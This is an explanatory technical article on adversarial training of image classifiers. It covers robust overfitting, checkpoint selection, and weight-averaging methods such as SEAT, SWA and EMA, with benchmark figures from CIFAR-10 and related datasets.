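# Intermediate weights in adversarial training: why most methods discard them and what averaging them gains

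## Adversarial training and the claim that it wastes its intermediate weights

Adversarial training makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, harder to fool. If a network has learned only from ordinary images, an attacker can make it mislabel an image by changing the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. In adversarial training, the network learns from images altered in this way, and the training program generates new ones at every step to fool the current version of the network. Most research on the method uses small image collections, especially CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. Almost all the evidence on intermediate weights comes from such collections, and it may not hold for large images, text or sound.

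A neural network has millions of weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a training run adjusts them tens of thousands of times. The full set of weights at one moment is a weight state, a saved state is a checkpoint, and the sequence of states in a run is its trajectory. Most methods return a single state and discard the others. Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* that discarding them is a waste.

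### What happens in a training run

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as another valid image that the classifier labels incorrectly and whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single pixel value, and the common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of three colour channels, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels.

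Training needs a number to push down. That number is the loss, ℓ, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Write θ for the weights, f for the network and δ for the attacker's change to the image. The objective of adversarial training is then:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

The expression is called "min-max" because it puts a maximization inside a minimization. The attacker first picks the change δ that raises the loss most for the current weights. Training then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them.

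Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so programs approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At each step it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves every value by a fixed amount κ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget:

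xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + κ · sign ∇ₓ ℓ( f(xₖ; θ), y ) )

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which pulls the perturbation back within the budget. Wang and Wang take ten steps of 2/255 in training. Without the projection, ten steps in one direction would add up to 20/255, well past the budget of 8/255.

One step of training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images, commonly 128.
2. Run PGD on each of them against the current weights θₜ.
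3. Compute the loss on the altered images, and move the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets how far.
4. Store the result, θₜ₊₁, in the memory that held θₜ.

The claim of waste concerns the intermediate weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which makes 391 batches of 128 per pass (an "epoch"). Training updates the weights after each batch, so a run of 120 epochs produces about 47,000 sets of weights, each overwriting the one before.

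These intermediate weights also take a lot of computation to produce. Each update follows ten rounds of attack, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) say in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. On one graphics card, Wang and Wang's plain adversarial training run took 272 minutes for ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and 1,534 minutes for a larger one.

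### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Zhang and colleagues formally count an image as an error if any change within the budget leads to a wrong label. Leaving the image unaltered is one of the permitted changes, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and in practice it is far lower. For ResNet-18 after plain adversarial training, Wang and Wang report 84.32% clean accuracy and 48.29% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

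Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under all permitted changes, but no experimenter can try them all. An attack finds only some of the failures, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. A weak attack misses more failures, which makes a fragile network look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein identified two reasons why PGD can be such a weak attack. First, its step size is fixed, so the loss levels off after a few iterations and running the attack for longer adds little. The second and more serious problem is the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing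 any of its decisions. One published CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, even with an improved step size, but 40.22% under a mixture of attacks.

That mixture is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built so that nobody has to tune it. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same procedure with a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by another gap between scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect;
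- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and for 48 of them they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the one model without a drop, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports AutoAttack accuracy for each defence it covers, of which there were more than 120 according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

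AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and researchers can only occasionally check how close that limit is to the true value. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, Croce and Hein measured 93.96%, and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The small gap is reassuring, but it comes from one network on an easy task.

The choice of attack can change which training method looks more robust. Wang and Wang tested GAIRAT, a method that weights training images by how many PGD steps it takes to make the model misclassify them. On ResNet-18, it beat plain adversarial training by about 6 points against 20-step PGD (54.76% to 48.29%) but lost by about 13 against AutoAttack (31.25% to 44.37%). A claim that some treatment of a model's weights improves robustness deserves little trust until someone has tested it with AutoAttack or an equally strong attack.

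### The criticism, and the two claims inside it

After surveying earlier methods, Wang and Wang criticize them for assuming "that the optimal weights of a classifier appear in its prime". These methods therefore discard all the other weights produced during training, which Wang and Wang think could help training get closer to the optimum. Their method, SEAT, keeps a running average of the weights during training and returns that average.

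Later in the paper, Wang and Wang use "in its prime" to mean the stretch of a run when accuracy is highest, before it declines. This can happen halfway through a run, not just at the end. So they are disputing the belief that one moment of the run, whenever it comes, holds the best weights. In the abstract, they write that recent work has tried to find "the unique optimal point in the weight space".

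Three rules for what a run returns are in play here.

**The last state.** The program returns whatever weights are in memory when training stops. This needs no extra data and no extra storage.

To select the best single checkpoint, the program saves checkpoints at intervals, attacks each one on held-out images, and returns the one with the highest robust accuracy. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal et al., 2021) uses 1,024 held-out images and a 40-step PGD attack. Researchers call this selection early stopping, even when training continues to its planned end.

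The program builds one network by combining the weights of many states as β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + … + β_Tθ_T, where the coefficients β add up to 1. Alternatively, it keeps several networks and averages their outputs.

Returning a single state means setting one β to 1 and the rest to 0, so the dispute is over whether spreading the coefficients over several states works better than using only one. The rules can also be combined, as Rebuffi and colleagues do with weight averaging and early stopping.

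The complaint that adversarial training wastes its intermediate weights combines two claims. The first is that the final weights are not the best ones reached during training. If only this is true, it is enough to save checkpoints and pick the best, without averaging. The second, bolder claim is that some combination of the weights beats every individual checkpoint. SEAT depends on this second claim.

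They call for different tests. To learn whether the last state is the best, compare it with the best checkpoint. To learn whether a combination beats every single state, compare the combination with the best checkpoint too, and not with the last state. An average that beats the last state may have done no more than dodge a decline late in the run, which picking a good checkpoint would also have done. (Strictly, "every single state" would mean attacking all 47,000. The best of the saved checkpoints has to stand in for them.)

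Neither claim implies the other. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the training data included 20 million artificial images, and the best single model came at the end of the run. This leaves open whether combining weights from different points in the run would have produced a better one. Rebuffi and colleagues found that with 500,000 additional images, robust accuracy no longer fell late in training, but averaging the weights still raised it.

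### How returning one state became the default

The training objective partly explains why most methods discard intermediate weights. Its solution is a single θ, and the formula does not include the path training takes to reach it. Researchers who wanted more robustness worked on the terms in the formula. Wang and Wang divide their work into methods that change how training generates adversarial examples and methods that change the loss.

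Two methods that change the loss, TRADES and MART, are often used for comparison. TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images. Giving the penalty more weight raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. When the TRADES team raised that weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack went from 26.53% to 50.64%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. MART, from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trains on the altered images with a strengthened loss and applies a similar penalty, mainly to images the network gets wrong even without an attack. (Yisen Wang, MART's first author, also co-wrote the SEAT paper, so the criticism covers one of his own methods.)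 Both methods change the calculation inside a training step but still return only the final weights. The published pseudocode for each overwrites one set of weights until training stops and then outputs it.

Adversarial training methods also discard intermediate weights out of habit from ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) note in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the common practice in deep learning is to "train for as long as possible", and that many studies had found no undue harm in it. If accuracy on new images holds steady or improves until the end of training, the final weights are as good as any, and there is little reason to save the others. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues showed that robust accuracy on test images falls late in the run, an effect known as robust overfitting.

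*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the settings of 21 implementations and found only two that stopped training early, TRADES and that of Rice and colleagues. The TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. The count probably overstates how common the last-state rule was, because a team can train to the end and still report an earlier checkpoint. Wang and colleagues did something similar with MART. Their pseudocode returns the final weights, but their results for the larger network give both the best and the last checkpoint. They explain that they did this because the TRADES paper had reported the best robustness that occurred during training, and they wanted nobody to question the comparison.

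The last-state rule was already becoming less common when SEAT appeared at ICLR in 2022. Pang and colleagues had called early stopping a default choice the year before, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used nearly the same words in 2023. Where early stopping is the norm, the claim about the last state is out of date, and the claim about single states is the one that matters.

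Rebuffi and colleagues credit two earlier groups with discovering that averaging weights can significantly improve robustness, and they built their own method on that finding. Wang and Wang knew of this line of work, since they cite another 2021 paper by Rebuffi's group and include a weight-averaged method from it in their comparisons. They nevertheless say in their abstract that no recent work had used the states along the training trajectory, when it would have been fairer to say that few had.

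## Whether the best weights come at the end of training

Plain adversarial training on a fixed set of images passes through better weights than the ones it ends with, often much better ones. The main evidence is the 2020 study that named robust overfitting.

### Best and final robustness in the same run

Rice and colleagues trained networks until the training error levelled off, and attacked the test images throughout training. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. They used ten-step PGD for both training and testing. For each run, they report the lowest robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) at any checkpoint and the average over the last five epochs.

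| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Best robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (as CIFAR-10, with 100 categories) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the final network misclassified about 820 more of the 10,000 adversarially perturbed test images than the best checkpoint did. Robust error on the training images kept falling, which is why this is called overfitting. Clean test error hardly changed (13.9% at the best checkpoint, 13.4% at the end), so someone tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

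The comparison makes the best checkpoint look slightly better than it is, because it sets the minimum of a noisy series against an average. Noise cannot explain much of the gap on CIFAR-10, though, where the error varied by only about 0.4 points over the last five epochs. The ImageNet figure is less reliable, because Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had released, and the final error varied by almost 9 points from epoch to epoch.

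Later work has found the same decline with stronger attacks and other networks. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) chose checkpoints on validation images and tested them with AutoAttack. Between the chosen checkpoint and the end of the run, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.51% to 42.31% for a small ResNet and from 51.94% to 45.87% for a larger one. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. With SGD, the usual choice, robust accuracy fell from 34.26% to 25.61% for a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and from 22.22% to 8.40% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the test used only 2,000 images. The decline also occurred with Muon, a newer optimizer.

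### Why the fall follows the learning-rate cut

In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, training looked normal for 100 epochs. Robust test error then dropped sharply just after the first cut in the learning rate, reached its minimum, and rose afterward. To check whether the cut was too abrupt, they tried gentler schedules on a smaller network: many small cuts spread over 500 epochs, a linear decline between epochs 100 and 150, a cosine curve, and a cyclic schedule in which the rate first climbs and then falls.

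Every gentler schedule had a worse best checkpoint than the abrupt cut. Most still reached their best well before the end of training, though the cyclic schedule reached its best near the end. The abrupt cut seems to produce both the peak and the decline after it. Tuning the cut made little difference: lowering the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 improved the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, and the decline remained.

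Wang and colleagues varied the size and timing of the learning rate cut. Without a cut, robust test accuracy stayed level to the end of the run. When they made a cut, early or late, accuracy began to fall, and larger cuts caused larger declines. They explain this as a contest between the attack and the training program. While the learning rate is high, the updates are too coarse for the network to fit the faint patterns that the attack adds to individual images, but after the cut it can fit them. To check, they took altered training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of it on them. The later versions classified fewer than a quarter of these images correctly without a cut, but most of them with one.

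This damages the network's behaviour on new images. Suppose the attack fools the network about a training image of a cat by adding faint patterns that the network associates with dogs. The image is still labelled "cat", so once the network can fit such detail, it learns that these dog patterns mean "cat". An attacker can then disguise a real dog by adding more dog patterns, which are easy to find when starting from a picture of a dog. If this is right, pairs of classes that the network confused in one direction on training images before the cut should become confused in the other direction on test images after it. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, which grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero in runs without one.

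However, cutting the learning rate probably speeds up a decline in robust performance that would happen anyway. On SVHN, where Rice and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.01, the decline began before any cut. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, kept the learning rate fixed and still saw robust test error rise in all but their small networks. In a larger network, the error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, several times the length of a normal run.

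### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Researchers do not agree on a single cause, and several of the proposed causes overlap.

Dong and colleagues attribute the overfitting to wrong labels. An altered image keeps the label of the original, even though the alteration may have made it more ambiguous. If an altered cat should count as a cat only nine times in ten, then about a tenth of the labels on such images are in effect wrong, and a network that trains long enough will memorize them. They tested this by altering a set of training images once, at a budget of 16/255, and then training on it in the ordinary way, with no attack during training. The network overfitted markedly. It did not when they instead added random noise of up to 80/255, which degrades an image without pushing it towards another class. This is good evidence that the altered images themselves can cause overfitting,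 even without an attack that responds to the network as it trains. The account also predicts less overfitting at small budgets, as experiments show. It is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that overfitting was worst at a budget of about 10/255 and milder beyond that.

The trouble may also be concentrated in a minority of images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. For each design, they identified the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks got wrong even at their most robust epoch. ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images out of 50,000. They then built training sets in which these images made up between 0 and 20% of the total. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widened as that share increased.

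Their theory, which covers a simplified two-layer network, gives a reason. Images that the network can learn stop influencing the weights once it has learned them. The others keep changing the weights, and since the network cannot represent what makes them recognizable, it can only fit them by memorizing their random noise. In this model, robust test error goes to zero if every training image is learnable, but if even a few are not, it stays at or above about one half, the error rate of guessing between two classes. An earlier theoretical paper, *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), derives a similar result and shows that clean accuracy can survive because the network learns enough of the true pattern to classify unaltered images, even though it relies on memorized noise for the altered ones.

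The number of hard images cannot fully explain how much robustness a network loses after its peak. Lee and Chung found only 1,559 of them for a Wide ResNet, less than a third as many as for ResNet-18. Yet in the AutoAttack results above, a Wide ResNet of the same design lost slightly more robustness than the small ResNet did. Perhaps a bigger network is better at memorizing hard images, even though it has fewer of them.

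*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines what the network loses during training. Some visual features are shared by several classes, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. Wheels help to tell a truck from a frog, but they also raise the score for "car", which training penalizes because each image has only one correct label. In a 200-epoch run, the network's use of shared features grew until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had dropped considerably by the end. Wei and colleagues' interpretation is that once the loss is low, giving up shared features is one of the few ways left to lower it further. The evidence is mostly correlational, but it is directly relevant to the complaint about waste because it suggests that weights from the middle of a run contain something useful that the final weights have lost.

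Another common explanation for robust overfitting is sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Wang and colleagues note that several groups had found the loss becoming much sharper during robust overfitting, but it is unclear whether the sharpness causes the overfitting or only accompanies it. Yan and colleagues also tried SAM, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, and their results support a causal role. A Wide ResNet trained with SAM had 46.08% robust accuracy at the selected checkpoint and 46.20% at the end, whereas the same network trained with SGD fell from 44.11% to 37.23%. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) counts against this, reporting that sharpness rises early in adversarial training and then oscillates with a downward trend. That result concerns large learning rates, so sharpness could still rise after the learning rate is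 cut.

### What an earlier checkpoint did for TRADES

The choice of checkpoint can change which training method looks best. The TRADES paper reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which researchers took as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training, but the result depended on stopping soon after the learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues reran the TRADES code on a longer schedule, the best checkpoint had 44.1% robust error, close to the published figure, and the error rose to 50.6% by the end of training.

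When they then gave plain adversarial training the same advantage, its best checkpoint had 42.3% robust error, slightly lower than that of TRADES with the same network design and 20-step attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the gains newer methods had made over plain adversarial training. They had picked both checkpoints using the test images, which makes both error rates a little too low, but equally so.

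Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) partly disagree in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They selected checkpoints on separate validation images for every method and tested with a stronger mixture of attacks that included parts of AutoAttack. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy, against an average of 50.80% over ten runs of plain adversarial training. With 500,000 additional images, the figures were 59.45% and 58.41%. The lead of about one point is probably real, since it is more than four times the standard deviation between plain runs, although the TRADES figure comes from the better of two runs.

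Gowal and colleagues were less impressed by MART, which matched TRADES without the extra images but did slightly worse than plain training when both used them. One large MART network had 71.08% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

The AutoAttack results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the advantage of TRADES is narrow. In a comparison of selected checkpoints, TRADES led plain adversarial training by 0.6 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 but trailed it by about the same amount on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Rice and colleagues therefore overgeneralized slightly, but they were right about the relative sizes of the effects. In their replication, the choice between an early and a late checkpoint of TRADES made a difference of 6.5 points, several times the difference between TRADES and plain training.

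### Runs that do end at their best

Standard runs without extra data reach their best weights before the end of training, but extra data can change this. The 20 million generated images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* removed the late decline in robustness altogether. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images with machine-made labels, robust test error no longer rose much, but it fluctuated by nearly 10 points between epochs. Selecting a checkpoint therefore still helped, as the best one had 40.2% robust error, while the last five epochs averaged 47.1%.

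A short run can also end with its best weights. Rice and colleagues trained for 50 epochs with a cyclic learning rate and a single-step attack, which takes less compute than a multi-step one. The final robust error was 53.22%, about as good as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with the same kind of attack (53.7%). But they had to pick the right number of epochs, because the network was undertrained with fewer and overfitted with more. Finding that number requires trying several run lengths, which is effectively a form of checkpoint selection.

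Researchers still select a checkpoint for most other runs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, keeps the one with the best robust accuracy on validation images. Whether one checkpoint is enough depends partly on how well researchers can choose it.

### The limits of choosing one checkpoint

Selecting a checkpoint requires images that the network has not trained on, but holding them out can reduce robustness only slightly. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to pick a checkpoint with 46.9% robust test error, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run. Larger validation sets reduce robustness more. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), robust accuracy fell from 55.83% to 54.58% as the held-out set grew from 1,000 to 8,000 images, probably because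 fewer images were left for training. That experiment recombined past weights instead of selecting one checkpoint, but selection loses the same training images.

A small validation set gives noisy estimates. On 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 53% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing all checkpoints on the same images makes comparisons between them more reliable than that, but differences of a few tenths of a point are still mostly due to chance. Selection can also pick a much worse checkpoint than the last one. Yan and colleagues used a small validation subset and acknowledge that this may bias their results. In one of their runs on a large vision transformer, the selected checkpoint scored 9.22% on the full test set and the last state scored 13.48%, even though they had selected for robustness to the same kind of perturbation.

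Choosing weights by their score on the test images requires no held-out data, but it inflates the reported score because the highest of 200 noisy measurements is partly due to luck. The 0.2-point difference that Rice and colleagues found suggests that the inflation is small, at least for that network. Still, methods in this field often differ by a point or less, so selecting on test data can account for part of a method's lead. Rice and colleagues urged others to use validation sets for this reason.

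The peak is also short, and its position varies. In the TRADES replication on the original schedule, the best of all 100 epochs came right after the first learning-rate cut. In the run Wei and colleagues describe, it came at epoch 108 of 200, eight epochs after the usual place for a cut. The training times Gowal and colleagues give imply a peak about five-sixths of the way through. Saving a checkpoint every 20 epochs could easily miss the peak, and nobody can fix the right epoch in advance for a new dataset or network. Frequent testing takes computation. Gowal and colleagues attacked 1,024 validation images with 40 PGD steps each time, and doing that after every epoch would add roughly 7% to the computation for a run with ten-step training attacks.

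Clean and robust accuracy usually peak at different epochs, so even perfect checkpoint selection involves a trade-off between them. For the small ResNet of Wang and colleagues, clean accuracy was 81.61% at the selected checkpoint and 84.67% at the end of training, so choosing the more robust weights lost about 3 points on unaltered images. The ImageNet run of Yan and colleagues is an exception, since clean accuracy also fell, from 56.02% to 51.03%. Better validation data would not remove the trade-off, because selection can only return weights that the run passed through.

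## How weights are averaged, and what averaging does to noise and drift

Weight averaging sets each of the network's millions of weights to a weighted mean of its values from many states of the training run. The run itself may never have passed through the resulting set of weights. The averaged weights form a single network of the usual size, so classifying an image takes no longer than with any checkpoint.

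### Equal means and moving averages

Stochastic weight averaging, or SWA, gives every included state the same share. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced it for ordinary training. In most of their runs on small images, they train a network normally for about three-quarters of the planned epochs, then hold the learning rate constant at a fairly high value so that the weights keep moving. From then on, the program adds one state to the average per epoch. (In a variant where the learning rate repeatedly falls and jumps back up, it adds one state per cycle, when the rate is lowest.) If the average θ′ already covers n states, a new state θ changes it to:

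θ′ ← (n · θ′ + θ) / (n + 1)

The program needs only one extra copy of the weights, because it can discard each state after adding it.

An exponential moving average, or EMA, gives recent states a larger share. Its update is:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

The decay rate τ is slightly below 1. A new state starts with a share of 1 − τ, and every later update multiplies that share by τ, so a state that is k updates old has a share of (1 − τ)τᵏ. Gowal and colleagues apply this rule after every training step. They set τ to 0.995 per 1,024 training images and adjust it to the batch size. With batches of 512 they use √0.995, or about 0.9975, so that two updates together multiply older shares by 0.995.

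An EMA with a decay rate of τ = 0.9995 mostly averages weights from the last few epochs. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) uses this rate in its comparison, under common settings, of more than twenty versions of adversarial training that need less compute. It trains in batches of 128 and holds out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which leaves 383 steps per epoch. An EMA's memory is usually measured as 1/(1 − τ), or 2,000 steps (5.2 epochs) in this case. Weights from within that window make up about 63% of the average. Weights more than k steps old together make up τᵏ of it, so at the end of a 100-epoch run, the first 80 epochs (more than 7,660 steps old) contribute 0.9995⁷⁶⁶⁰, or about 2%.

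An EMA therefore averages mostly the weights from the last few epochs. Wang and Wang describe SEAT as "uniting states of every history model", which is true only in the sense that every state has a nonzero share. Giving the early part of a 100-epoch run a substantial share would require a τ of about 0.99997, and the average would then include many poorly trained states.

### SEAT step by step

SEAT combines adversarial training with an EMA. The program keeps the raw weights θ, which training adjusts, and the average θ′, which starts as a copy of them. At step t, it does the following:

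1. Carry out one step of plain adversarial training, using the raw weights θ for both the attack and the update.
2. Set the decay rate for this step to α′ = min(α, t/(t + c)), where α is the long-run decay rate and c is a constant.
3. Update the average: θ′ ← α′θ′ + (1 − α′)θ.

When training ends, the program returns θ′. The average never influences how the raw weights are trained.

The formula for α′ includes a warm-up that reduces the influence of the random initial weights on the average. Without it, at a decay rate of 0.9995, those weights would still make up 83% of the average after 383 steps. With c = 1, the warm-up sets α′ to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which makes θ′ the unweighted mean of all states so far. Once t/(t + 1) reaches α, the rule becomes an ordinary EMA.

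During the warm-up, the average has a memory of 1 + t/c steps, or roughly the latest 1/c of the run so far, so a larger c shortens it. Wang and Wang tried values from 0 to 10,000 and found that large ones reduced robustness, probably because they leave too little averaging. With c = 10,000, the decay rate reaches only 0.82 by the end of a 120-epoch run, so even then the average has a memory of fewer than six steps and is almost the same as the raw weights. Small values of c did little harm, because an EMA soon discounts the early states.

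### Which weights the attack targets

In SEAT, PGD attacks the raw weights during training, but users receive the averaged weights. Gowal and colleagues also attack the raw weights and use the average only for evaluation. The training attacks therefore never target the averaged network, but PGD and AutoAttack target it directly during testing.

This mismatch could be a weakness. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem for prediction ensembles, where several networks vote or average their outputs. If training attacks each member separately, the altered images are less effective against the ensemble that users receive. Attacking the whole ensemble instead exposes each member to a weaker attack and makes the members more alike, because they train on the same altered images. Much of an ensemble's benefit comes from differences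 between its members.

They argue that weight averaging largely avoids this problem because the states it combines lie close together, so an attack tuned to the current state should be almost as strong against the average. Their method, SWAAT, also copies the average into the raw weights at the end of every epoch, so training and its attacks restart from the average. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SWAAT starts from epoch 100 of a plain adversarial training run, includes every step in a four-epoch window, and uses four times the usual learning rate.

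Hwang and colleagues describe their average as an equal mean over the window, but their pseudocode computes an EMA with a decay rate of 0.9994. The four-epoch window contains 1,564 steps, so an exact equal mean would require storing 1,564 sets of weights in order to drop the oldest at each step. The pseudocode instead multiplies the old average by 1,563/1,564 and adds 1/1,564 of the new weights. During warm-up, it takes an equal mean until the window is full, as SEAT does with c = 1.

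The different settings give the average a memory of similar length. The decay rate that Gowal and colleagues chose gives a memory of about 205,000 images, or 4.1 epochs of CIFAR-10, compared with four epochs for SWAAT and 5.2 for the benchmark.

### Batch normalization and cost

Averaged weights can fail completely if the network contains batch normalization layers, as many image classifiers do. These layers rescale signals by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. During training, each layer computes both numbers from the current batch and also collects the values it will use in testing. Those stored values describe the signals that the raw weights produced, but the averaged weights produce different signals.

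The remedy is to recompute the statistics by running images through the averaged network. Izmailov and colleagues do this with one extra pass over the training data after training. In Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, an EMA with outdated statistics did no better than guessing, and recomputing them on 4,096 training images solved the problem.

SWAAT requires new statistics after every epoch because training continues from the averaged weights. Hwang and colleagues expected to need adversarial examples to compute these statistics, which would have meant running extra attacks. They were surprised that unaltered images gave similar final results, and could not explain why.

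Averaging takes almost no compute compared with the attacks, because it adds only a weighted sum of two sets of weights to a training step. Wang and Wang trained ResNet-18 in 273 minutes with SEAT and 272 minutes with plain adversarial training. On their larger network, SEAT took ten minutes longer. Pan and Yao measured 7,027 seconds with averaging and 6,954 without it, and peak memory rose from 1.30 to 1.39 gigabytes.

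### How averaging reduces noise

Each training step uses a small batch of images, so the gradient is partly random and the weights jitter. A model with a single weight shows how much of this jitter an EMA removes. Suppose the weight fluctuates around a fixed value θ*, so that θₜ = θ* + nₜ, where the noise nₜ has mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that the noise at steps k apart has correlation aᵏ.

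This kind of noise arises near a minimum of the loss. If the loss there has the shape ½h(θ − θ*)², a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from θ* by 1 − ηh, which is the correlation a, and adds fresh noise from the batch. The noise fades within a few steps where the loss is steep (large h), but where the loss is nearly flat, a is close to 1 and the weight wanders slowly.

The error of a long-running EMA is the weighted sum of past noise:

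e = (1 − τ) · (nₜ + τnₜ₋₁ + τ²nₜ₋₂ + …)

Its variance is a sum over all pairs of past steps. Each step paired with itself contributes (1 − τ)²σ²τ²ᵏ, and adding these up over all k gives (1 − τ)²σ²/(1 − τ²). Pairs that are d steps apart contribute the same total multiplied by 2(aτ)ᵈ. Adding up all the distances multiplies the total by 1 + 2aτ/(1 − aτ), which equals (1 + aτ)/(1 − aτ). Because 1 − τ² = (1 − τ)(1 + τ), the result simplifies to:

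variance of the EMA / variance of the raw weight = (1 − τ)(1 + aτ) / ((1 + τ)(1 − aτ))

For a = 0.9 and τ = 0.99, the ratio is about 9%, so the typical fluctuation shrinks to about 30% of its original size. The table gives the ratio for other values, where an epoch is 383 steps.

| Decay rate τ | Memory, 1/(1 − τ) | Variance left, a = 0.9 | Variance left, a = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps (0.3 epochs) | 8.7% | 91% |
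| 0.999 | 1,000 steps (2.6 epochs) | 0.9% | 50% |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 steps (5.2 epochs) | 0.5% | 33% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps (26 epochs) | 0.1% | 9% |

An EMA easily removes fast jitter, but slow wandering largely survives unless the memory is much longer than the wandering takes to change direction.

In ordinary training, a single state can contain a lot of noise. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.05, which is too high for the weights to settle. Individual states late in the run classified about 65% of the test images correctly, while the equal mean of the states from epoch 140 onward classified 81.7% correctly.

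Lowering the learning rate also removes noise, which leaves less for averaging to remove. The same team found that in ordinary training with a falling learning rate, an EMA performed about as well as the final weights.

The model also helps explain why the frequency of averaging makes little difference. Wang and Wang compared averaging after every step with averaging once per epoch and found that the accuracy curves were nearly the same around their peak. Averaging every step gave slightly higher clean accuracy and a slower decline after the peak.

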